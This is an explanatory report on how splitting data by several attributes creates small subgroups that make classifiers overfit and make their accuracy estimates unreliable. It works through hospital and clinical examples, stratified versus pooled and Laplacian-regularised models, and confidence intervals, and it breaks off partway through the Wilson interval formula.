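# Small subgroups in classifiers split by several attributes: overfitting, statistical significance and unreliable accuracy estimates

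## What happens to a dataset when it is split by several attributes?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes, such as hospital patients who will or will not return within 30 days. Its developers fit it to past cases whose outcomes they know, then measure how often it is right on other cases. A classifier that works for most people may work badly for some of them, and one overall accuracy figure can hide this. Researchers therefore divide their data by categorical attributes such as sex, age band or ethnicity. A subgroup is the set of cases that share the same value for every attribute in the split, such as women over 80 of one ethnicity.

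Comparing groups by one attribute at a time is often not enough. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of Black men and white women but only 75% of Black women and white men, with equal numbers in all four subgroups. Its accuracy is then 85% for men, women, Black people and white people, so comparing by sex or by race alone shows no difference. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, give this kind of case as a reason to look at combinations of attributes. They also point out that each added attribute makes the groups smaller, which complicates training, and more numerous, which complicates evaluation.

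Developers and researchers use subgroups in two ways. Some developers train a separate classifier on each subgroup's data, and the resulting set is called a stratified classifier. They hope that patterns specific to one subgroup, such as older women, will be easier to detect without everyone else's data. Others train one pooled classifier on everybody and measure its performance in each subgroup separately, which is called disaggregated evaluation. Small subgroups cause two problems for a stratified classifier. A classifier trained on 30 people can overfit, meaning that it learns accidental patterns that hold only for those 30, and there are few people to test it on. A pooled classifier has far more training data, but its test results in a small subgroup are just as unreliable.

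In *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) distinguish two problems with small groups in predictive models in education. A model may serve a small group badly because the training data held few of its members. Separately, researchers may measure the model's performance on that group inaccurately. One dataset they mention has 831 white students and 4 Native American students.

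### The arithmetic

The number of subgroups is the product of the number of values each attribute can take. Two sexes and four age bands make 8 subgroups, and adding four ethnicities makes 32. N people in K subgroups average N/K per subgroup, so each new attribute divides the average subgroup size by its number of values. Ten yes/no attributes make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subgroups, so 5,000 people would average fewer than five per subgroup. The attributes can also be non-demographic. *meval* (2025), which describes a software toolbox for subgroup comparisons, combines gender and age with technical parameters.

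The average is also a poor guide to the size of the smallest groups, because people are not spread evenly over the values. Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, assembled records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals and hospital networks. Of the 69,984 patients in their final dataset, 74.7% were white and 4.5% fell under "other" race; 66.2% were over 60 and 2.6% were 30 or younger; 53.2% were women. If these attributes were independent, each subgroup's share would be the product of these shares. White women over 60 would make up 0.747 × 0.662 × 0.532, or about 26%, which is about 1,315 people in every 5,000. Men of "other" race aged 30 or younger would make up 0.045 × 0.026 × 0.468, or about 0.05%, fewer than 3 people in 5,000. The average over the 24 subgroups of that split is 208. Real attributes are correlated,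 so actual counts will differ from these products, but some subgroups are nearly empty because small shares multiply.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a version of the same hospital records. They split an evaluation dataset of 5,000 patients into 32 subgroups, using four race categories, four age bands and two genders. The dataset includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. The average subgroup has 156 patients, but 8 of the 32 have fewer than 10 and nearly half have fewer than 25. Analysts commonly leave out groups this small or merge them with others.

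This happened with ordinary attributes and broad categories. Adding data enlarges the subgroups only in proportion to the whole dataset. The 5,000 came from a pool of 73,988 hospital admissions, and if the shares held, using the entire pool would increase the six to about 90.

### Training and test data

Developers split their data into a training set for fitting the classifier and a test set for measuring it, so only some of a subgroup's members are available for each. They keep the test set separate because a classifier can score well on the examples it was fitted to merely by reproducing them. Training usually gets the larger share, but Herlihy and colleagues used only a quarter of their data for it because they were studying evaluation. The table assumes that a team has only the 5,000 records and holds back one fifth of them for testing. The last column applies a readmission rate of 9%,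 roughly what Strack and colleagues found.

| Group | Records | Expected in the test set | Of these, expected readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5,000 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Women | 2,689 | 538 | 48 |
| Women over 80 | 620 | 124 | 11 |
| Hispanic women over 80 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Cross-validation is the usual way to get more out of scarce data. In the five-fold version, the analyst splits the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. This tests all six Hispanic women over 80, one or two per round, but there are still only six of them. Gaël Varoquaux, a contributor to the review *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data and warns against very small ones. He also objects to adding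 up the errors from all the rounds as though they came from one independent test, because the cases tested in one round helped to train the classifiers in the others.

Very large datasets reach the same limits after slightly more splitting. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict death in hospital, using more than 250,000 intensive care admissions from two databases. After a split of 60% for training, 20% for validation (choosing among candidate models) and 20% for testing, 50,650 admissions remained for the comparison across 158 subgroups. There were enough patients with a cardiac diagnosis to support a conclusion. When this group was also split by age, cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest score on the paper's index, which combines disagreement between the models with the death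 rate, but there were too few of them to be classified as a high priority.

### Measures that count only one class

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, so every member of a subgroup counts towards it. Many researchers care more about a particular kind of error. The positive class is the outcome of interest, such as readmission or death. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier misses, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly flags. Sensitivity, also known as recall or the true positive rate, is one minus the false negative rate. When a classifier scores each case, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no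 better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

At a readmission rate of 9%, about 56 of the 620 women over 80 are positives, and only those 56 count toward the false negative rate. Among the six Hispanic women, the chance that nobody was readmitted is 0.91⁶, or about 57%. In that case the false negative rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and so is the AUC, because it needs at least one case of each class. For comparing two groups' true positive rates, the relevant number is the count of positives in the smaller group, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) observe in *KAISEN* about audits of clinical risk models.

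Both reductions, the test split and the rare class, occur in a study of deaths in intensive care. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) used 17,883 hospital stays for training and 4,400 for testing. Splitting the data by five ethnicities, two genders and three kinds of insurance produced 30 subgroups. In the test set, these ranged from 9 to 817 patients, with a median of 45.5, and the median number of deaths per subgroup was 5. In at least half of the subgroups, the estimate of how many dying patients the model misses is therefore based on five deaths or fewer.

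Even a fairly large subgroup can have this problem. The test set contained 106 Black women whose insurance was neither Medicaid nor Medicare, and 5 of them died. The model correctly predicted 2 of those 5 deaths, a sensitivity of 0.40. For Black women on Medicare, it predicted 17 of 18 deaths, a sensitivity of 0.94. This gap would be alarming if it were real, but one more correct prediction in the first group would have raised its sensitivity to 0.60. Al Noman and colleagues themselves describe the lower estimate as imprecise.

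### The vocabulary of uncertainty

A sensitivity calculated from only five deaths is unreliable because of sampling error, the gap between a value measured on a finite sample and the value in the whole population. Another 106 women from the same population might have given a very different sensitivity.

A confidence interval is a range around the measured value, computed by a procedure that, over repeated samples, produces ranges containing the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes such intervals in the long run, not any single one.

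A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference, such as between a classifier's accuracy for two subgroups. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Tests on small subgroups have little power, so a large p-value may mean only that the subgroups had too few people to detect a difference.

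For most simple tests, the "other assumptions" in that definition include independence between observations. Datasets about people often violate this assumption.

### Repeated records from one person

The diabetes "patients" are hospital admissions. The 5,000 come from a pool of 73,988 admissions covering 55,157 people, some of whom were admitted several times. A patient brings the same medical history and much the same body to a second admission, so a classifier that misjudged her once is fairly likely to do so again. Her second admission therefore adds less information than a new patient's first. To avoid this problem, Strack and colleagues kept only each patient's first admission. This, together with removing patients who died or went to a hospice, reduced their dataset from 101,766 admissions to 69,984.

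Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry about as much information. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of records, m is the average number of records per person, and ρ is the correlation between records of the same person. All N records count in full if ρ is 0, while the formula gives N/m, the number of people, if ρ is 1. Similarly, Littenberg and MacLean (2006) note in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* that if all patients of one medical practice were identical, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one.

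With 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person, and ρ = 0.6, the formula gives 600/12.4, or about 48. Much weaker correlations still matter. In *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians*, a correlation of only 0.2 in a planned trial with ten electrode insertions per patient multiplies the required sample by 2.8, from 32 electrodes per group to 90.

Patients in the diabetes data average 1.34 admissions each, so even at ρ = 1 the effective size of the whole dataset would fall by only about a quarter. But in a subgroup of six records, a single frequently admitted patient could supply several of them.

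The problem is much worse in speech data. Herlihy and colleagues also analysed the word error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets from just 105 speakers, or about 41 snippets each. When they treated the snippets as independent, they found strong evidence (p-values below 0.001) that race and gender interact, meaning that adding the separate effects of race and gender did not fully explain the error rates of the four race-and-gender groups. When they first averaged each speaker's snippets into one value, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, while the separate effects of race and gender remained. They cautiously chose not to claim an interaction.

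Adding records from new people therefore makes an estimate more precise than adding the same number of records from people already in the dataset. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) calculates 95% confidence intervals for 400 hand-labelled texts, assuming a true performance of 0.90 and ρ = 0.1. The interval extends 0.043 to either side of the estimate with 10 texts from each of 40 people, and 0.093 with 50 texts from each of 8 people.

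Repeated records can also put the same person in both the training and test sets. A flexible classifier may then recognise the person and repeat the known outcome, which raises its measured accuracy without making it more accurate on new people. A common precaution is to split the data by person. For example, *Automated diagnosing primary open-angle glaucoma from fundus image* divided its eye images into five parts by patient, so that nobody appeared in more than one.

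In the review by Little and colleagues, the contributors disagree about how far this precaution goes. Varoquaux holds that a method meant for new patients should be tested on new patients, but that a tool that follows a known patient over time should be tested on that patient's later measurements. Max Little is responding to an article by Sohrab Saeb and colleagues that favours splitting by person. He argues that when each person's data cluster around that person's own values, leaving whole people out gives the training and test sets different distributions, which may make the classifier look worse than it is. He would rather find the feature that identifies the person and fix it.

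Varoquaux's rule seems to fit most claims about subgroups better, since the claim is usually about women over 80 in general, not just those already in the dataset. But the rule makes small subgroups even harder to divide. Six records from three people allow at most three separate test sets, each with one person.

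## Should each subgroup get its own classifier?

Stratifying would give the Hispanic women over 80 their own classifier, fitted to at most six records, and it would almost certainly overfit. A pooled classifier avoids this problem but applies one rule to groups that may differ. The choice depends on whether overfitting or ignoring those differences causes more error.

### How a classifier fits noise

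A linear classifier takes d numbers for each case, called features, such as age or a blood test result. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. Training means finding the coefficients and constant that classify as many training cases as possible correctly.

Suppose a subgroup has 20 training cases and 30 features. If positive cases are labeled +1 and negative cases −1, requiring each case's total to equal its label gives 20 equations in 31 unknowns (the 30 coefficients and the constant). These equations have a solution whenever no case's features are a weighted sum of the other cases' features with weights adding up to one. Precise measurements almost always meet this condition.

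This argument holds whatever the labels are. If coin flips replaced the real outcomes, the equations would still have a solution and the classifier would still score 100% on its training cases, but it would be right only half the time on new cases with coin-flip outcomes.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 covers larger groups too. N cases have 2ᴺ possible labellings. If they are in general position, the number of these that a linear classifier can reproduce perfectly is

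2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For N up to d + 1, this equals 2ᴺ, so the classifier can fit every labelling. With two features, for example, a straight line can separate three points in all 8 ways, but four points in only 14 of the 16. With 30 features, the classifier can fit every labelling of 31 cases, about 96% of the labellings of 50 cases, exactly half of those of 62, and fewer than one in 10,000 of those of 100. A perfect training score on 20 or even 50 cases is therefore no evidence that the features predict anything.

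Nearly half of Herlihy and colleagues' hospital subgroups had fewer than 25 patients. In subgroups that small, a separate linear classifier with 30 features could fit almost any pattern of readmissions. Medical features are often yes/no answers, so two patients may have identical features but different outcomes, and no classifier can get both right. Such pairs lower the training accuracy a little but do not make the classifier any better.

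Overfitting continues in larger groups, in a milder form. Ordinary least-squares regression fits a linear rule by minimising squared errors. If the true relationship is linear and the features are normally distributed, its squared error on new cases exceeds that of the best possible rule by an expected

σ² × d / (n − d − 1)

where n is the number of training cases and σ² is the variance of the noise, the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict. With 30 features, the excess is 158% of the noise variance at n = 50, 43% at n = 100, 3% at n = 1,000 and 0.6% at n = 5,000. Statisticians call this error variance, because it arises from coefficients that would come out differently in another sample.

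### What one rule for everyone gets wrong

A pooled classifier trained on all 5,000 patients has little variance, but its rule may be wrong for some groups. Suppose men have a disease exactly when they show a certain symptom, and women have it exactly when they don't show the symptom. Suppose also that half the patients are men and half of each sex has the symptom. Separate classifiers for men and women would classify everyone correctly. A pooled linear classifier that receives sex and symptom as inputs can be right on at most three of the four combinations, so it misclassifies at least a quarter of the patients. More data would not help, because no linear rule fits all four combinations.

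In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) use a pattern like this to prove a general result. They define the cost of coupling of a family of classifiers as the largest possible gap, over all data distributions, between the loss (average error) of the best single classifier in the family and the loss of the best set of separate classifiers. With two groups, the cost of coupling is at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size. Because this is a worst case, it proves that pooling can increase the loss a lot, but not that it usually does.

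According to the least-squares formula, a rule with 30 features adds an error of 43% of the noise variance when fitted to a subgroup of 100 people, compared with 0.6% when fitted to 5,000 people. A separate rule therefore helps the subgroup only if the pooled rule's misfit there is larger than the difference between these two errors. For a subgroup of 1,000, the misfit needs to exceed only about 2.5% of the noise variance.

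Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, analyse the same trade-off for classifiers. They compare separate classifiers with a group-blind one, which does not receive the attribute as an input, and judge each design by its error in the group where it does worst. With unlimited data, splitting cannot increase this error, because each group could always keep the shared rule. With a limited sample, it can. For two groups, the gain from splitting lies, with probability at least 1 − δ, between these limits:

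- lower limit: ½ × disagreement − distance − 3λ − Ω
- upper limit: disagreement + Ω

Disagreement is the share of a group's cases on which the two separate classifiers make different predictions; the lower limit uses the group where it is larger, and the upper limit the group where it is smaller. Distance measures how much the two groups' features differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, and λ is the average training error. Splitting therefore promises most when the groups have similar features but need different rules. The last term depends on the size n of the smaller group:

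Ω = 4 × √[(2D ln(6n) + 2 ln(8/δ)) / n]

D, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the classifier's complexity as the largest number of cases it can be trained to fit however they are labelled. By Cover's result, D is 31 for a linear classifier with 30 features. Because the lower limit subtracts Ω, a small group or a complex classifier makes that limit negative, so splitting could do harm.

The theorem shows which factors matter, but it is too loose to calculate the harm in a small subgroup. With D = 31, n = 20 and δ = 0.05, Ω is about 15.7, although no gain or loss can exceed 1. Ω falls below 1 only once the smaller group has about 11,200 cases. The accompanying experiments on 40 public datasets do not measure this harm either, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with at least 8,000 cases in each group. The experiments do support the large-sample part of the theory.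 Splitting helped little wherever the two groups' best classifiers were similar, and helped a lot in the two datasets where these classifiers differed but the features were alike.

A more flexible pooled classifier can sometimes remove the need to split. In an example from the same paper, two groups are classified using a single feature. One group's values centre on −μ, and those above −μ are positive. The other group's values centre on μ, and those below μ are positive. Any rule with a single cut-off is wrong for at least half of one group. But if μ is large, a rule that predicts "positive" between −μ and μ is right for nearly everyone, without using group membership. The experiments fit this pattern. Splitting noticeably improved logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) on every dataset where both the features and the best classifiers differed between groups,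 but it improved decision trees only a little on some of them.

### Clinical models that became worse for some groups

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, measured what happens to each subgroup when a clinical model starts to use group attributes. They took six medical datasets and divided each by two attributes, usually age and sex, into four or six subgroups. They trained on 80% of the records and tested on the other 20%. Their baseline was a generic model without the attributes, which they compared with three designs:

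- one-hot encoding, which adds a yes/no input for each value of each attribute
- intersectional encoding, which adds a yes/no input for each subgroup
- decoupling, which produces a stratified classifier ("separate" in the table)

They repeated this with logistic regression, random forests (collections of decision trees) and neural networks, giving nine models per dataset. The table gives their results for logistic regression. The last four columns show the drop in test error, in percentage points, compared with the generic model, so a negative number means the error rose.

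| Dataset | Records | Subgroups | One-hot, overall | Separate, overall | Separate, best subgroup | Separate, worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 181 | 4 | −1.3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
| apnea | 1,152 | 6 | −1.0 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| cardio_eicu | 1,341 | 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| cardio_mimic | 5,289 | 4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| saps | 7,797 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |
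| mortality | 25,366 | 6 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |

Separate models reduced the overall error in five of the six datasets, but in five of the six they also increased the error of at least one subgroup. In the saps data, the overall error fell by 0.4 points while one subgroup's error rose by 23.3 points. This dataset is fairly large, but one of its two attributes is HIV status, and presumably few of the patients are HIV-positive.

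The smallest dataset shows how hard these numbers are to interpret. The heart data have 181 records and 26 features, with an average of about 36 training records per subgroup before the researchers adjusted for unequal class sizes. By Cover's formula, a linear classifier with 26 features can fit 99.9% of all labellings of 36 cases in general position. The separate models still reduced the overall error by 2.6 points, but their AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.817, so they ranked patients less well. With about nine test records per subgroup, misclassifying one more patient raises a subgroup's error by 11 points, which is more than the worst subgroup's loss.

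In four of the six datasets, at least one subgroup in models with one-hot encoding, the most common design for such models, would have had a lower error rate with the generic model or by reporting another subgroup's attributes. These differences were statistically significant at the 10% level, but across 28 subgroups, even one test per subgroup at that level would produce about three false alarms if there were no real differences.

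Overfitting cannot explain all of this harm, because some of it appears in the training data. In the obstructive sleep apnea data, adding age and sex by one-hot encoding reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. But training error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60, and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. One-hot encoding lets the model add one fixed amount for being female and another for being young, but the model cannot adjust the total for people who are both.

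An artificial example in the paper isolates this effect. Among 101 people, the 25 young men and 25 old women are positive, while the 24 young women and 27 old men are negative. The generic model predicts "negative" for everyone and makes 50 errors. The best linear model with one-hot encoding predicts "positive" for everyone except the old men. It makes only 24 errors, but all of them are on the young women, whom the generic model classified correctly.

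Suriyakumar and colleagues also studied a model that predicts deaths among 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury. One-hot encoding of sex and race reduced the overall test error by 1.4 points. According to the paper's table, the error fell by 8.1 points for white men but rose by 2.7 for Black men and by 1.9 for men of other races. The paper's text gives a different range of changes, from a rise of 5.2 points to a fall of 6.8. The simplest remedy is to use the generic model for the groups whose error rose. For Black women, a separate model did far better than both the generic model and one-hot encoding, with an error 33.1 points below the generic model's. For white men, a separate model did worse than one-hot encoding. No single design was best for every group, and the same was true across the six datasets.

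### Sharing some of the data

The three designs differ greatly in their number of parameters. With 30 features, a group-blind linear classifier has 31. For the 32 hospital subgroups, one-hot encoding adds 7 (3 for race, 3 for age and 1 for gender), making 38, and intersectional encoding adds 31, making 62. Separate classifiers have 992 parameters in total, and each subgroup's 31 are estimated from that subgroup's data alone. Designs with between 62 and 992 parameters could let subgroups differ in more than a constant while still sharing data between them.

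One such design, which Dwork and colleagues call transfer learning, trains a classifier for each subgroup on everybody's data. Records from the subgroup get full weight, and all other records get a weight of θ, which is between 0 and 1. Setting θ to 0 gives the subgroup a fully separate classifier, and setting it to 1 gives it a pooled one.

Their analysis also shows when other people's data stop being useful. Let Δ be a limit on how much the groups can differ in the advantage that one classifier has over another. If Δ is small, a classifier that works better for everyone else will probably also work better for this subgroup. The θ that minimises their bound on the subgroup's error is zero once the subgroup has at least

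(2/Δ²) × ln(2|C|/δ)

members, where |C| is the number of candidate classifiers and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 2,120 members. It falls to 530 if Δ is 0.2 and rises to about 8,480 if Δ is 0.05. Below the threshold, the best θ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so this analysis favours partial sharing for nearly every small subgroup. The exact numbers come from a cautious bound, and Δ is rarely known.

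Dwork and colleagues chose θ by cross-validation and tested the method with least-squares regression on 47 public datasets, each with two groups of at least 100 examples. On some datasets, fully separate models did significantly worse than a pooled model that had the attribute as an input. Transfer learning significantly improved the separate models on some datasets, and the combined method reduced error much more often than it increased it. The experiments used an arbitrary yes/no feature in place of a sensitive attribute such as sex, so they provide little evidence about how much real demographic groups differ.

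Separate classifiers can also share training data from only one class. The same paper describes image classifiers trained to recognise people wearing suits, using 462 pictures of men in suits but only 44 of women in suits. The separate classifier for women learned from those 44 pictures and from all 1,295 pictures of people without suits, men included. Its ten highest-ranked women differed from the pooled classifier's in only two cases. One of the pooled classifier's choices was a woman in a tuxedo, which suggests it had learned what men's suits look like. Both designs were 94.5% accurate, and the researchers present the result only as an anecdote.

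Some of these designs may be illegal. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions forbid using different classification methods, or even different weights on the same attributes, for different demographic groups in tasks such as hiring.

### Laplacian-regularised stratified models

A single θ treats all outsiders alike, although a 37-year-old woman probably has more in common with a 38-year-old woman than with an 80-year-old man. Tuck, Barratt and Boyd (2019), in *A Distributed Method for Fitting Laplacian Regularized Stratified Models*, use such similarities. They draw a graph in which every subgroup is a point and lines connect similar subgroups. If the attributes are sex and age in years, 37-year-old women have lines to 36- and 38-year-old women and to 37-year-old men. Each subgroup k has its own list of coefficients θₖ (a different use of the letter θ), and training chooses all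 the lists together by minimising

Σₖ [ℓₖ(θₖ) + r(θₖ)] + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖²

ℓₖ is the total loss of subgroup k's classifier on its own training cases, and r is ordinary regularisation, a penalty that discourages large coefficients. These two terms alone would give a conventional stratified classifier. The last term, the graph penalty, multiplies the squared distance between the coefficients of each pair of connected subgroups by a weight Wᵢⱼ. Neighbours can still differ, but only where differing reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty.

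If all the weights are zero, the penalty disappears and each subgroup has a separate classifier. If the weights grow without limit and the graph is connected, the coefficients become the same for every subgroup, which gives a pooled classifier that ignores the attributes.

Small subgroups borrow more from their neighbours than large ones do, even with the same weights, because ℓₖ is a sum over cases and grows with the subgroup, while the penalty does not. For example, in a model with one coefficient and squared loss, a subgroup's data alone might give a coefficient of 1, while its only neighbour stays fixed at 0. With n cases and weight W, the fitted coefficient is then n/(n + W). At W = 50, this is 0.09 for a subgroup of 5, close to its neighbour's value, and 0.91 for a subgroup of 500, close to the value from its own data.

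A subgroup with no training cases also gets a classifier, which is a weighted average of its neighbours' classifiers. In one example, Tuck and colleagues give lines between adjacent ages a weight of 500 and lines between the sexes a weight of 10. If the data included no 37-year-old women, the coefficients for that subgroup would be 49.5% those of 36-year-old women, 49.5% those of 38-year-old women and 1% those of 37-year-old men, apart from the small effect of r.

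Ethnicity has no natural order, so its groups don't form an obvious chain of neighbours. A developer can connect every ethnicity to every other one, or connect them all to an artificial central point that has no data and acts as a shared average. When there are several attributes, the method combines one graph for each. In the hospital example, the classifier for the six Hispanic women over 80 would then use information from Hispanic women in the next age band, Hispanic men over 80 and women over 80 of other ethnicities.

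*Eigen-Stratified Models* (Tuck and Boyd, 2020) adds the restriction that each coefficient, as it varies across subgroups, must be a combination of the m smoothest patterns over the graph. A pattern is smooth if neighbouring subgroups have similar values. Mathematically, the patterns are the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, and the smoothest have the smallest eigenvalues. In a model with a subgroup for every day of the year, m = 7 allows a constant plus waves that repeat once, twice and three times a year. On a connected graph, m = 1 gives the pooled classifier, and setting m to the number of subgroups gives the full Laplacian model.

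### Measured gains with little data

The two papers compare separate, pooled and Laplacian models on several datasets with few training cases per subgroup. Their main measure is the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the actual outcomes. The house price example instead uses the root mean squared error of the log price. Lower values are better in every row.

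| Task and measure | Training cases per subgroup | Test cases | Separate | Pooled | Laplacian | Eigen-stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease, log-likelihood | 65 | 63,000 | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.596 |
| Temperature in Atlanta, log-likelihood | 4.2 | 6,100 | 0.448 | 0.488 | 0.394 | 0.378 |
| House prices, squared error | 6.5 | 5,399 | 1.514 | 0.316 | 0.181 | – |
| Mesothelioma, error rate | 2.2 | 33 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 | – |

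The cardiovascular example is the most informative for classifiers split by demographic attributes. Tuck and Boyd divided the records of about 70,000 patients into 54 subgroups by sex and age in years, and deliberately trained on only 5% of the records. Separate classifiers did worse than a pooled one, and the Laplacian model, which partially shares information between subgroups, did better than both, though the gain was modest. The geometric mean of the probability given to the true outcome was 51.8% for the separate classifiers, 54.1% for the pooled classifier and 55.0% for the Laplacian model. These differences are far too large to be sampling error, because most of the remaining records were used as test data.

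In the temperature example, the task is to predict the distribution of temperatures for each hour of the day in each week of the year, which makes 1,248 subgroups. Separate models beat the pooled one even though each had only about four measurements, because temperature depends so strongly on the season and the hour that ignoring both is worse than fitting a model to so little data. In the house price example, where the subgroups are small squares on a map, separate models with ten coefficients and 6.5 sales each failed badly. Subgroup size alone therefore does not determine whether to split. In all of these examples, partial sharing did better than both separate models and a pooled model on the measure in the table.

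The mesothelioma result is the weakest of the four, although it comes closest to the problem this report covers. Tuck and colleagues had 324 patients, 96 of whom had mesothelioma, and 134 possible combinations of sex and age. The error rates in the table correspond to 15, 10 and 9 mistakes among 33 test patients, so the Laplacian model misclassified only one fewer patient than the pooled model. By log-likelihood, the pooled model was slightly better, at 0.73 against 0.76. A rule that never predicts the disease would be wrong for 29.6% of the whole dataset, which is about the pooled model's error rate on the test patients. The researchers also picked the graph weights by hand and recommend a validation procedure for real use.

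### Choosing the graph weights

The weights matter most where the data are scarcest, because the classifier of an empty subgroup depends entirely on its neighbours and their weights. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Graph Learning and Model Fitting in Laplacian Regularized Stratified Models*, prove that small changes in a weight can then cause arbitrarily large errors if the neighbours' coefficients differ greatly in size. Suppose the true coefficient of an empty subgroup is 2 and its two neighbours have coefficients of 1 and 101. The estimate is correct only if the neighbour with the coefficient of 101 has exactly 1% of the total weight. At 2%, the estimate is 3, or 50% too high. Cheng and colleagues argue that trying out a grid of weights would take too much computation in such cases, because the grid would have to be very fine.

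Alternatively, they learn the weights and the classifiers together. Minimising the original objective over the weights as well would set all of them to zero, so they add a term that rewards a well-connected graph. Another term keeps the weights near an initial guess and favours graphs with few lines.

On the mesothelioma data, the learned weights reduced the error from 24.2% to 21.2%, which is again one patient out of 33. The baselines also differ between the two studies of these data. The pooled model had an error of 30% in the first study and 33.3% in this second one, and the separate models had errors of 45% and 39.4%. These differences are at least as large as the gain from learning the weights. The best model's AUC was only 0.583, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

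A larger test used 1,599 Portuguese red wines, divided by density and sulphate content into 100 subgroups with about 13 training wines each. The error in predicting quality was 31.2% for the pooled model, 28.1% for separate models, 27.8% for a Laplacian model with a hand-designed graph and 26.6% for one with a learned graph. The learned graph got 4 fewer of the 320 test wines wrong than the hand-designed graph, but its AUC was lower, at 0.789 against 0.802. These results make learning the graph a reasonable option when nobody knows which subgroups are similar, but they do not show a clear advantage over sensible manual choices.

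Learning the weights can itself lead to overfitting. A graph of 134 subgroups has 8,911 possible connections, but the mesothelioma training set had only about 291 patients. Tuck and colleagues' original design needs only two weights for that dataset, one for sex and one for age. A developer can choose these two shared weights with validation data from all subgroups together, whereas six records are far too few to choose how much one subgroup should borrow.

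## How far can a measured accuracy lie from the true one?

Several of the comparisons between separate and pooled classifiers depended on one or two test patients. We can use probability theory to calculate how large an error to expect from such small tests. Suppose a team trains a classifier, then tests it on n independent cases from one subgroup. Let p be its true accuracy, the share it would get right in the subgroup's whole population, and let p̂ be the share it gets right in the test. Here we consider only the gap between p̂ and p for this one fixed classifier. Training again on other data would produce a different classifier with a different p, and cross-validation results include that variation too.

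### The standard error

Score each test case 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score in the population is p. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average squared score is also p, so the variance of one score is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the number of correct answers has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get p̂ divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between p̂ and p:

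SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with 20 cases, 3.4 with 80 and 1.7 with 320. In the hospital data, a test set of one-fifth of the cases would include 124 women over 80, giving a standard error of 2.7 points at that accuracy. For Hispanic women over 80, it would be 12.2 points even if the team tested on all six of them. The formula does not include the subgroup's share of the population, so a rare group needs as many test cases as a common one to reach the same standard error at the same accuracy.

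The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of correct answers. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90%, tested on 20 cases, gets all 20 right 12% of the time and 16 or fewer right 13% of the time. So in about a quarter of such tests, the measured accuracy is either 100% or at most 80%.

### Three intervals for 18 correct out of 20

The standard error depends on p, which nobody knows. The usual textbook interval, called the Wald interval, simply uses p̂ instead. About 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the 95% interval is

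p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 18 correct out of 20, this is 90% ± 13.1 points, or 76.9% to 103.1%. No accuracy can be above 100%.

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927, also relies on the normal distribution but does not put p̂ into the standard error. It contains every candidate value of p for which the observed p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that candidate. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

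[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

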